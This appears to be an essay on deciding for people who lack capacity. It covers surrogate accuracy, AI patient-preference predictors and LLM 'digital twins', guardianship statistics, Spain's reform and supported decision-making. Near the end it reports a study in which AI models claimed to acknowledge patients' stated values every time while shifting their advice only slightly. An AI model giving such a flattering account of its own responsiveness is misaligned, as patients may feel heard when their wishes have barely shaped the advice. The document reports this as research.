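Even when respondents knew that a patient with dementia had asked for treatment in writing, they recommended against it more often than not. Some may have thought that the patient would have changed their mind, and others that the patient's life was no longer worth prolonging, regardless of the request. The second group would be applying a best interests standard, or perhaps acting on their own fears, instead of using substituted judgment.

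The respondents all judged short written stories about strangers. The stories left out how severe the dementia was, how likely the patient was to survive and how good the patient's life had been before. A real daughter would know some of this, but she would also be frightened and tired, so she might do better or worse than the respondents.

### From a population rule to a personal predictor

If many surrogates are no better than a rule about what most people want, doctors could consult the rule. Shalowitz and colleagues built a simple one from opinion polls. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. On some of the scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the patients' own surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Both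 figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones left out.

On average, then, years of marriage or friendship seem to have given surrogates no advantage over what anyone could learn from a poll. But the rule and the surrogates could have been right about different patients. A wife may know that her husband is one of the few who would want treatment in a coma, which the rule will always miss, and then misjudge a choice on which he agrees with most people. If so, a doctor who consulted both might predict better than either alone.

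*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) traces how the idea of predicting patients' choices developed. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a full patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use data from large surveys to estimate an incapacitated patient's choice from features such as age, sex, education and religion. Doctors and families might consider the estimate as one part of their discussion, or treat it as a default that they could set aside. Lamanna and Byrne later proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would also search health records and social media.

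The most ambitious version is the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, which Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024. They would further train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on one patient's emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Relatives and doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in a 2026 update, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, that they have not yet finished their own prototype.

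*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) describes three simpler models, trained on data from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a European survey of ageing. The models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, one added information likely to be in health records, and one drew on the person's other preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the people's own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. Starke had earlier criticised the P4.

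In Meier and colleagues' sample of couples from the same survey, 63.3 per cent wanted resuscitation, so a model that always predicted "yes" would be right about that often. The prototype does roughly seven percentage points better, which is a real gain, but it is still wrong about nearly three people in ten on a yes-or-no question. Funer and Hempeler mention other early feasibility studies, so more prototypes may follow.

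It is not obvious what such a machine should learn to predict. A post on the BMJ's blog site describes a plan for a resuscitation assistant. The developers could have trained it to predict the instructions in patients' records, what the patients would have wanted, or what patients and doctors would have agreed after talking it over. These can differ, and the recorded instructions are much easier to obtain than the other two. But a machine trained on a hospital's past records might learn to predict the hospital's usual practice rather than what its patients would want.

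### Objections to the personal predictor

Critics of the original predictor complained that it would treat a man according to what other people of his age and religion want, and that even a correct answer would have no connection with his reasons. The P4 is meant to answer this complaint by using evidence about the man himself. Earp and colleagues imagine it citing a 1990 email in which John, after a friend's father lost the ability to communicate, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state.

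Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the email exists, John's family should simply read it. Training a model on it loses information about whom he was writing to and whether he was joking. If no such evidence exists, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, and the result may be misleading because it sounds like John. Marchegiani instead proposes a "patient preference retriever", which would search a patient's messages for relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and context.

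This argument is persuasive when the patient has said something clear, but less so when the evidence consists of many small clues. Suppose Ann never wrote about ventilators, but she turned down two operations, left hospital early whenever she could and moved house so that she would not need a carer. No single fact settles what she would want, but a good friend would infer something from the whole pattern. A retriever could collect these facts, and somebody would still have to weigh them. We would need experiments to find out whether a model would do that better than the friend.

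Earp and colleagues accept that the experiments are limited, because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether the prediction was right, and a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. The best available test is to compare predictions with healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses. The researchers suggest also asking people who are close to losing capacity, and asking them again if they recover. But a machine that predicts healthy people's answers perfectly will also copy their mistakes, such as expecting dialysis to be far more miserable than it is.

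Critics also disagree about how accurate a predictor must be. Some want certainty, which relatives cannot offer either. Others say it should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question a surrogate's judgement. Earp and colleagues answer that even a predictor no better than a typical surrogate would help patients who have nobody to speak for them, and might relieve families of some of the burden. The first point seems right, but when a patient has a devoted daughter, a predictor that is right two or three per cent more often gives a doctor little reason to overrule her.

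Funer and Hempeler raise a different problem, which more accurate predictions would not solve. Drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that an advance directive is an act of choosing as well as evidence of what someone would choose, while a prediction is only evidence. This resembles Groll's point that Mr Johnson's refusal was a demand rather than another fact about his welfare. Funer and Hempeler would rather AI helped people think through and write down their wishes while they can. Refolo and colleagues note that most people never do so, and that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises.

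The two approaches can be combined. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's directive, which the person would then correct and approve. The person would see any mistakes while still able to point them out.

### AI copies of ordinary people

Part of the case for the P4 rests on more general attempts to simulate individuals. The best-known is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then tried to answer questions as each person would. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, the tests were a long-running survey of social attitudes, a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five social science experiments.

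The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent accuracy is relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers when asked everything again two weeks later. If someone gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time and the copy matches 68 per cent of the original answers, the copy scores 68/80, or 85 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, since we can hardly expect a copy to predict a person better than the person does. But the 85 per cent is not comparable with the surrogates' 68 per cent, which is unadjusted.

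*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives updated figures from the same project. On the attitudes survey, copies based on interviews scored 0.83 on this relative scale and copies based only on demographic details scored 0.74, so most of the score did not depend on the interview. On the economic games, where people make choices about money instead of describing their opinions, the figure was 0.66.

Other researchers have built "digital twins" from questionnaires. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins in one large public dataset, each based on more than 500 answers, were 71.7 per cent accurate, which is about 88 per cent of people's own consistency. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

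Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave those twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone would be to share a particular article. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

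| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model given no information about the individual achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over random guessing. Adding the detailed answers helped the model tell people apart, but the correlation rose only to about 0.2, which is weak. The twins also varied less than the real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires. A low average error often meant only that the model had stayed close to how people usually score, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

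Peng and colleagues repeated the test with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat the older GPT-4.1. Greater general ability did not make the twins more faithful, at least over that range of models and with that information. The twins were also often too rational, and tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions where their human counterparts made mistakes. A mind that knows a great deal may find it hard to predict the choices of someone who knows less.

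The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. If the same were true of a medical predictor, it would fail most often for patients who already have trouble getting doctors to listen to them.

None of this shows that individuals are unpredictable. Five hundred questionnaire answers may be the wrong kind of information, and nobody has tested a copy that has had years of contact with a person. Marchegiani adds that Park's team included each interview in the model's prompt, whereas the P4 would be trained on a lifetime of messages, so success with one method does not guarantee success with the other.

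### When a stranger's report beats your own forecast

The tests so far treat the person's own answer as correct, but people can be wrong about themselves, and an outsider sometimes has better information. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learnt only how much another student had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted more accurately. When students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, one stranger's reaction was also a better guide than the evaluation itself. Most people expected the profile and the evaluation to be better guides than another person's reaction.

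On a hedonist view of what is good, this counts against the claim that a being always knows best what will be good for it. The stranger had already had the experience, but she had no special insight into the person making the prediction and was not more intelligent. A more capable mind could use the same method on a large scale, by collecting reports from thousands of people who had moved to a certain town or taken a certain drug. But the method works because people react alike, and it was tested on brief events among students. Parenthood is harder to predict this way, because people's verdicts on it vary so much.

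In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire studied which things about a person others know better. The 165 participants rated their own personalities and were rated by friends and near strangers. Vazire compared the ratings with the participants' results on a set of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where people strongly want to think well of themselves. All three groups were about equally good at judging how outgoing someone was.

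The pattern roughly follows the division between means and ends. Your friend may know better than you whether you will pass a difficult course, but you probably know better how much the exams will frighten you. The first kind of knowledge helps an adviser predict what will happen, and the second matters more to whether the course is worth taking.

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss a "digital life model" that would start from a person's present values and then use evidence about how similar people actually reacted to a decision, including how far their reactions differed from what they had expected. This avoids relying only on forecasts that may be wrong, but it brings back the problem of deciding who counts as similar, which could be hard for the unusual people who most need individual advice.

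### Predicting a choice and knowing a good

People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only about 70 per cent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time. Some patients whose preferences changed may have learnt something from being ill. Others may never have had a settled view, and might have answered differently on another day.

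If the second explanation is often correct, nobody could predict such choices perfectly, and some of the surrogates' errors do not come from misunderstanding the person. On the scale Park's team used, a surrogate who was right 68 per cent of the time about someone who repeated 70 per cent of their own answers would score 97 per cent. That score is too generous, because people probably change their minds more over months or years than in the hour between a patient's interview and a surrogate's. Without both figures from the same patients, we cannot say how much better a more capable predictor could do.

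When people change their minds because they have learned something, a correct prediction of their earlier choice may serve them badly. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with a failing heart who refused a transplant as a child in 2008. She understood that she would probably die without it and said that she would not change her mind. A perfectly accurate machine would have predicted her refusal. She later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said, "I'm glad I changed my mind at the time I did".

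Wilkinson and colleagues warn that treatment can help to produce the preference that seems to justify it. This is a problem for a machine designed to predict what a patient will be glad of later. A girl who has the transplant and lives may be glad of it, but if she refuses and dies, she will never be able to regret refusing. A machine that learnt only from what survivors said would therefore tend to recommend treatment, even for a patient who had good reasons to want to go home.

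## The record of guardianship and supported decision-making

A guardian is someone a court appoints to make decisions for an adult, often called the ward, whom it considers unable to make them. Unlike a surrogate's wrong guess in an experiment, a guardian's mistake can harm the ward, who may have no legal power to object. Many wards have an intellectual disability. Others have dementia or a mental illness, and some of them reason well about most things.

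An American ward may need a guardian's approval to marry, sign a lease, make purchases or accept medical treatment, according to National Core Indicators' *What Do NCI Data Tell Us About People With IDD*. Some guardianships are limited to particular matters, such as money.

American states have different rules for how guardians should decide what is good for a ward. A 2017 model law, which states may adopt, requires guardians to try substituted judgment first, which means deciding as the ward would. Surrogates are often wrong about what a person would choose, however. Under the model law, guardians must act in the ward's best interests instead if they cannot tell what the ward would decide, or if that decision would unreasonably harm the ward.

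### Best interests or will and preferences

The law of England and Wales uses a best-interests standard for people who lack the capacity to make a decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to choose where to live but not whether to have surgery. An unwise choice does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.

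Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests, whether they are a doctor, a relative with a power of attorney or a judge. According to its official notes, the Act does not define "best interests" because it covers such a wide range of decisions. Instead, it lists duties. Decision-makers must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's own decision. They must also involve the person as far as they reasonably can, and consult carers where practicable. But the list does not specify how much weight to give a wish against, say, another year of life.

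Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity, the power to hold and exercise rights, on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, concludes that poor decision-making skills never justify taking this power away. It rejects tests like the English one because they are applied to disabled people in a discriminatory way and assume that the inner workings of a mind can be measured. The committee says governments should abolish guardianship and offer support that a person can refuse or end at any time. If nobody can work out what someone wants after significant efforts, it says decisions should be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests.

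The committee's 2014 text listed three features of substitute decision-making: the law removes a person's legal capacity, someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, *and* the decision-maker goes by the person's objective best interests. The United Nations (2018) made this position stricter by correcting "and" to "or", so even a court-appointed decision-maker who follows the person's wishes now counts as a substitute.

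The committee gave little guidance on what makes an interpretation the best one. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, criticises the tendency to treat "best" as simply meaning "most accurate". Mrs Rogoff's case shows why accuracy may not be enough. Her written instructions and her present fear of death are both genuine expressions of her wishes at different times, so her daughter could report both correctly and still not know whether to authorise treatment.

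The two standards will often lead to the same decision, since both require someone to find out what the person wants. They are most likely to conflict when the person's wishes are clear and following them would cause serious harm.

### Mr B and his foot

The Court of Protection, which hears English cases about people who lack capacity, faced such a conflict in September 2015. Mr B, a 73-year-old with diabetes and a badly infected foot, refused an amputation. He would probably die within days without the operation and might live for about three years with it, although the doctor who gave the three-year figure called it a "very approximate guess". The judge, Peter Jackson, refused to let the hospital operate against Mr B's will and gave his reasons in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015).

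Mr B had lived with a serious mental illness since his twenties. He heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, and believed that God did not want him to lose his leg. He also wrongly thought that the leg would heal with proper care. Whenever anyone tried to discuss the treatment, he became agitated and ended the conversation. Jackson therefore agreed with the psychiatrists that he lacked the capacity to make this decision. This meant that his refusal was only one of the considerations, whereas a competent patient's refusal, like Mr Johnson's, would have been decisive.

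The experts knew a great deal about the operation and disagreed very little about the medicine, but they were much less sure whether surgery would be good for Mr B. An independent psychiatrist favoured it "by a very fine margin" in his report, then told the court that he frankly did not know. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, also narrowly supported surgery.

Jackson went to the hospital and talked with Mr B for over an hour, with a nurse helping him understand what Mr B wanted to say. He learnt that Mr B found hospital suffocating and would not regret missing Christmas or his birthday, which was very close. Mr B did not want to go into a nursing home, because his partner had died in one. He was not afraid of death and believed he was going to heaven.

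Given these facts, Jackson decided that surgery was not in Mr B's best interests, writing that "there is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them". Mr B's care coordinator had called him "fiercely independent", and before his illness worsened he had lived alone, browsing charity shops and collecting books and clocks. He could never return to that life. Doctors would have had to sedate him to overcome his resistance, and the missing foot would have continually reminded him that they had ignored his wishes.

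Mr B had a false belief about his leg, but he also made clear what he wanted if the doctors were right. He told the judge, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation." If he had instead said that he longed to see Christmas and was refusing only because he expected the leg to heal, amputation would have served an end he already had, and a judge applying the English test might well have authorised it. The UN committee would still have objected, since it opposes all forced treatment.

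A better objection is that Mr B might have adapted to the amputation. A surgeon told the court that similar patients had come to terms with losing a limb, and the dialysis study suggests that people underestimate how well they will adjust. Mr B may have been making this mistake. But the surgeon's patients may not have believed, as Mr B did, that God had forbidden the operation, and nobody can check how he would have felt three years later.

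Jackson refused to automatically give less weight to the views of someone without capacity. He thought imagining Mr B without his illness and beliefs was no more meaningful than speaking of "an unmusical Mozart". But he also rejected a proposal from the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, to assume that a person's wishes settle their best interests unless there is good reason to think otherwise. *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (Series, 2016) notes the significant weight he gave to Mr B's wishes. Another judge could follow the same Act, give those wishes less weight and order the amputation.

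### Guardianship in neighbouring states

The best American data on how wards live come from National Core Indicators, a survey of adults who use state services for intellectual and developmental disabilities. In 2017–18, the proportion with a guardian ranged from 5.5 per cent in one state to 89.0 per cent in another, according to HSRI's *NCI Releases Data Brief on Guardianship* (2019).

The range is still about as wide. National Core Indicators' *National Report 2024-25* (2026) puts the proportion at about 12 per cent in Maryland and 90 per cent in Connecticut, with an average of 49 per cent across the states surveyed. Two-thirds of the guardians were relatives.

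Guardianship was far more common in North Carolina, where 88 per cent of the people surveyed had a guardian, than in South Carolina, where 19 per cent did. The samples differed in that 19 per cent of the North Carolinians lived in intermediate care facilities, a type of institution, compared with about 1 per cent of the South Carolinians. But even if everyone in those facilities had a guardian, about 85 per cent of the other North Carolinians would have had one too.

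People's need for a guardian is unlikely to vary this much between states, so local law and custom must explain much of the difference. In *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline*, Green and Buck (2026) describe how school staff often encourage parents to seek guardianship as a disabled child approaches 18. Their example is Alonso, an imaginary student with Down syndrome who has a job and a driving licence. His mother starts the process after a school meeting where nobody mentions an alternative. The National Council on Disability's *New federal research examines guardianships of people with intellectual, developmental disabilities* (2019) reports finding data that support the existence of this pipeline. Courts rarely undo a guardianship, so a hurried decision at 17 may last for life.

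The variation among states suggests that having a guardian is poor evidence that a person needs one. It does not show which states have the right rate, because a woman in South Carolina without a guardian may be making her own decisions, or her mother and the staff of her group home may be making them without a court order.

### Do guardians make wards worse off?

People with guardians make fewer of their own choices. National Core Indicators compared the two groups in its 2018–19 survey:

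| Share of people who had a say in | With a guardian | Without a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Where they live | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Whom they live with | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| Their daily schedule | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| What to buy with spending money | 86.7% | 94.1% |

People with guardians are also less likely to have a job. The 2012–13 survey included 12,213 people in 26 states. Among those with no paid job, 48.7 per cent had a guardian, compared with 33.7 per cent of those with an individual job in the community.

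These gaps could exist even if guardianship had no effect. People with more severe disabilities are more likely to have guardians and would find it harder to get a job anyway. Suppose 40 per cent of people with mild disabilities have jobs and 10 per cent of people with severe ones do, whether or not they have guardians:

| | With a guardian | Without a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disability | 20 people, 8 employed | 80 people, 32 employed |
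| Severe disability | 80 people, 8 employed | 20 people, 2 employed |
| Everyone | 16% employed | 34% employed |

In this example, people without guardians are more than twice as likely to work, even though guardianship has no effect on anyone. To avoid this problem, researchers need to compare people with similar disabilities.

*Examining the National Core Indicators' Potential to Monitor Rights* (Houseworth, Stancliffe and Tichá, 2019) controlled for level of intellectual disability and other known influences. People with guardians were still less likely to have a job and had less social privacy. That strengthens the case against guardianship, but it is not conclusive. Two people in the same category of disability may differ in health or behaviour, and a protective family that seeks guardianship may also discourage work, as it might have done without a guardianship.

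In an analysis by Nord and colleagues, which Green and Buck report, people with guardians were less likely to have a job as a goal in their service plan (odds ratio 0.75). If 40 per cent of people without guardians had such a goal, about 33 per cent of people with guardians would have one. Among those who did have the goal, people with and without guardians did not differ significantly in the kind of job they held. This suggests that some of the difference in employment arises from who has a job as a goal, and that guardians may matter most when somebody is deciding whether a person should look for work at all. A better test would follow similar people in states that changed their guardianship laws and compare them with people in states that did not.

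### What supporters do

Nearly 40 American states now recognise supported decision-making in legislation, according to Green and Buck. In a typical arrangement, a person signs an agreement naming a supporter, the kinds of decision the supporter will help with and the private information the supporter may see. A sister acting as supporter might explain in plain language what a lease says and what happens if the rent is late, but the person still decides whether to sign the lease.

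There is little evidence on whether supported decision-making improves people's lives. National Core Indicators cites a pilot project in Virginia whose participants became more independent, made better-informed decisions and had a better quality of life. That is encouraging, but people who join such a project probably already have somebody they trust. Someone whose only regular contacts are paid staff might benefit much less.

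*Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers on how people get help with ordinary decisions. Sixty-nine were purely qualitative and mostly concerned people's experiences. Only 11 of the 81 used or directly discussed supported decision-making. Adults with intellectual disabilities generally wanted both to decide and to have help. In one study, those with more chances to make decisions were happier, though happier people may also live in places that allow them more choice.

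Several studies describe support that is hard to distinguish from control. Some staff offered a choice after they had begun to act, or steered the conversation towards the answer they wanted. Many older people had retired because their carers asked them to. In a survey about contraception, parents and staff reported supporting people's decisions, but the disabled adults rarely had the final say. Relatives often redirected a choice they considered unsuitable because they were sure they knew the person best. Relatives were also sometimes the person's strongest advocates, and challenged staff who wanted to move an ageing brother or sister into geriatric care.

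Some steering may be unavoidable. In *Care and choice architecture*, Demic, van den Breemer and colleagues (2024) interviewed relatives of Norwegian adults with intellectual disabilities and interpreted good support as a kind of choice architecture, the idea behind Sunstein and Thaler's nudges. If forty shirts overwhelm a man, his mother may hold up two. This helps him choose if she picks shirts he likes, but he has very little choice if she follows her own taste instead. An observer might be unable to tell which she has done. Demic and colleagues emphasise that the helper must attend to the person's own preferences.

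Mental health services have a similar gap between principle and practice. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, observe that most patients want a say in decisions about their treatment and many professionals agree they should have one, yet reports of patients being left out are widespread.

### Spain abolishes guardianship

Spain has gone further than most countries in putting Article 12 into law. Law 8/2021 took effect on 3 September 2021 and ended the guardianship of adults. As Peiteado Mariscal explains, courts can no longer declare a person legally incapable, and disabled people should receive whatever support they need to exercise their rights. Arrangements that people make for themselves take priority. The law also recognises de facto guardians, usually relatives who already help someone without a court order. A court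 can appoint a curator to provide support, and in exceptional cases the curator may decide on the person's behalf. The curator must then try to make the decision the person would have made, considering their life history, beliefs and values.

Spain kept a form of substituted judgment for people whose wishes nobody can discover. Courts still have to decide when informal help is enough. According to *When care becomes law*, they sometimes accept a de facto guardian and sometimes require a curator. *Un cambio trascendental en décadas*, in the notaries' magazine notin.es, reports a complaint from the disability sector that some judgments keep unnecessary controls.

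The change is also slow to reach people already under guardianship. *The Value of Transitional Provisions* (2025) treats the period the law allows for dealing with older judgments as a guarantee against discrimination. Membrives‐Barniol, Carbó‐Carreté and Guàrdia‐Olmos, in *Supported Decision‐Making Inventory* (August 2026), still classified 56.9 per cent of 510 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Catalonia as under legal guardianship. They recruited through service providers that agreed to take part, so the figure may not hold for Spain as a whole.

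Their main purpose was to test a questionnaire, but they also found that people who reported more available support tended to report *fewer* opportunities to make decisions. The relationship was strong, and reformers might not expect it. People with greater needs may receive more help and be offered fewer choices, or helpers may take over. Guardianship was also associated with fewer opportunities, even after the researchers adjusted for the officially recognised degree of disability, but they advise caution because the data did not fully meet the assumptions of their analysis. A survey taken at one time also cannot show what Law 8/2021 changed, which would require asking the same people about their lives before and after losing a guardian.

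### When somebody else has to decide

The strongest case for keeping some form of substitute decision-making concerns people with profound impairments. A woman who does not use language may show clearly that she loves music and hates being cold, but nothing she does expresses a view on whether a surgeon should replace her heart valve. Her family can call the decision their best interpretation of her will, but they are making it, and it may be safer to admit this so that a court can hold them responsible. Hernandez, writing about dementia, argues that Spain's emphasis on following a person's wishes is causing many problems because some patients with severe cognitive impairment cannot make the necessary judgments.

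Cases are harder when a person's wish seems to come from the disorder itself. Within days of the new law taking effect, Spain's Supreme Court considered the case of a man with a hoarding disorder who had filled his home with rubbish and refused help. The court imposed support against his will. It reasoned that his disorder kept him from recognising how far he had declined, and that leaving him alone out of respect for his wishes would be a social cruelty. The UN committee would probably call this substitute decision-making, since the man could not refuse the support. Mr B's illness also affected his wishes, but he had a settled view of his own death and of what he would lose by surviving, whereas this man, on the court's account, did not understand what was happening to him.

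Supporters can exploit people too. A nephew who claims to be helping his aunt change her will may leave no sign that the decision was not hers. The committee accepts that relying on others for support may make exploitation more likely, and wants safeguards against fear, deception and manipulation that also respect a person's right to take risks and make mistakes. A court can at least demand accounts from a guardian, but a private agreement between relatives may never come to anyone's attention.

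Guardians exploit people as well, and they have more power to do it. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation by guardians over two decades. In 20 cases it examined closely, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The office chose these cases because they involved proven abuse, so they show how safeguards fail but not how often. Its investigators also used false identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, to meet certification requirements for guardians in four states.

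The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship, California's name for guardianship of an adult, while she continued to record and perform. She told a court in 2021 that the people in charge had made her work against her will and would not let her have a contraceptive device removed. National Core Indicators (2021) credits her with drawing national attention to the potential for exploitation, but notes that most people who seek guardianship of someone want to protect that person.

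Good intentions do not remove the problem, because the ward often depends on the guardian to pass on a complaint or pay for a lawyer. Dahl doubted that guardians would stay devoted once they had power, and his doubt applies here on a small scale. Guardians can therefore serve their wards badly because they are greedy or because they never have to hear that they are wrong, and the available records rarely show which. The records also do not show that guardians were unable to know what their wards wanted.

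These risks are a reason to appoint a substitute decision-maker only when help with deciding has failed, to limit the substitute to as few decisions as possible, and to have someone outside the family check regularly. That check may do little if nobody asks the ward what they want, so the reviewer should see the ward alone.

### Helping someone form a view of the good

In papers published in 2007 and 2009, the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis question whether a person has to form a view of the good alone for it to be their own. They argue that most of us develop our ideas of a good life with other people's help, and that someone with a severe cognitive disability may simply need more help. They are responding to liberal political theories, which usually assume that each citizen has a view of the good and can revise it. That assumption seems to leave out people with severe cognitive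 disabilities, who cannot form such a view alone.

They compare the helper to an artificial leg. The leg does some of the walking, but the wearer still chooses where to go. Similarly, a helper can do some or even all of the reasoning needed to assemble a person's idea of the good without substituting their own.

Suppose Maria does not speak and has to move house. Her helper might proceed like this:

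1. She notices that Maria laughs on the bus to the coast and turns away in the crowded day centre.
2. She forms a guess that Maria likes movement and dislikes noise.
3. She tests the guess with a quiet train journey and a noisy boat trip. Maria loves the boat, so perhaps she minds crowds rather than noise.
4. She compares notes with a brother who has known Maria since childhood, and they revise the account together.
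5. They use it to choose between two homes, arrange for Maria to spend a weekend in each, and watch how she responds.

The helper supplies memory, comparison and planning, while Maria's reactions determine what counts as success. This is a promising answer to the sceptic, because the helper's superior reasoning is useful only if the helper keeps checking how Maria reacts. It also differs from asking what Maria would have chosen without her disability, since she might then have preferred the noisy flat near the university.

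A helper may write the account herself without realising it. Something like this happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper steadied a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Families received long messages, and many helpers sincerely believed that they were only giving physical support. In controlled tests in the early 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed answers matched what the helper had seen. The helpers had made this mistake despite being sincere and paying close attention. Before the weekend visits, two people who know Maria should therefore each write down what they expect her to do, preferably without consulting each other.

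Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka extend the idea to domesticated animals in *Zoopolis* (2011). They argue that dogs, cows and other domesticated animals belong to our societies and should count as citizens. Citizenship usually requires people to have and communicate a good of their own, follow social rules and take part in shaping them. Donaldson and Kymlicka think domesticated animals can do versions of all three through "dependent agency", which they exercise with the help of humans who know them well and respond to what they express. For example, if an owner sometimes lets a dog choose the route of its walk, the dog can show something about how it wants to live by pulling towards the river every morning.

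On this view, people should give individual animals real options as well as asking what their species needs. Preference tests offer such options under controlled conditions, and a farmer can do something similar by leaving a barn door open and seeing which cows go out. Donaldson and Kymlicka still allow humans to restrict animals for protection, and to limit their breeding in some circumstances.

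The extension to animals is weaker than the original because the helper's reading is harder to check. Maria cannot speak, but other people can recognise many of her expressions because they are human too, and the law could let an advocate challenge her helper. Owners misread even familiar dogs, and very few dogs have anyone to challenge the owner's reading. Some decisions also cannot be settled by what an animal expresses. The owner of the sick dog can learn how it copes with an hour in a crate, then a day, and perhaps find a kind of confinement it tolerates better. She would still have to decide for herself whether another year of life is worth a month of confinement.

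## How AI systems already act on people's interests

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as the results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors working alone with textbooks and online references scored 36 per cent, and doctors without them 22 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

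The cases were simulations, Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, and nobody's health depended on the answers. A trial with real patients is planned at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. An earlier study there gives some reason to expect that such results will carry over to real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in tests based partly on patients the hospital's emergency department had already treated.

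Microsoft announced its results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), but they cover only diagnosis, the part of medicine where the patient's wishes matter least. Each test case has one expected answer, regardless of whether the patient wants to live as long as possible or go home soon. When choosing a treatment, two patients with the same disease may reasonably make different choices.

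### Telling a model what the patient wants

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether AI models change their medical advice when a patient states a preference. The two test cases were based on real care notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave each of four models each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with an added sentence, such as one putting quality of life above length of life, for a total of 104 answers. The models also rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

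| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average change after a stated preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |

The largest possible change on this scale is four points, so the models moved by 13 to 27 per cent of that. (Basu's discussion gives 3 to 7 per cent, which does not match the paper's index.) Statements about risk and quality of life had the most effect. Yet the models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time a patient stated any, so a patient might feel heard even if the advice had hardly changed.

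Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Telling it to list the patient's values before reasoning did not help. Making it score each treatment against those values helped a little, but the gain was not statistically significant.

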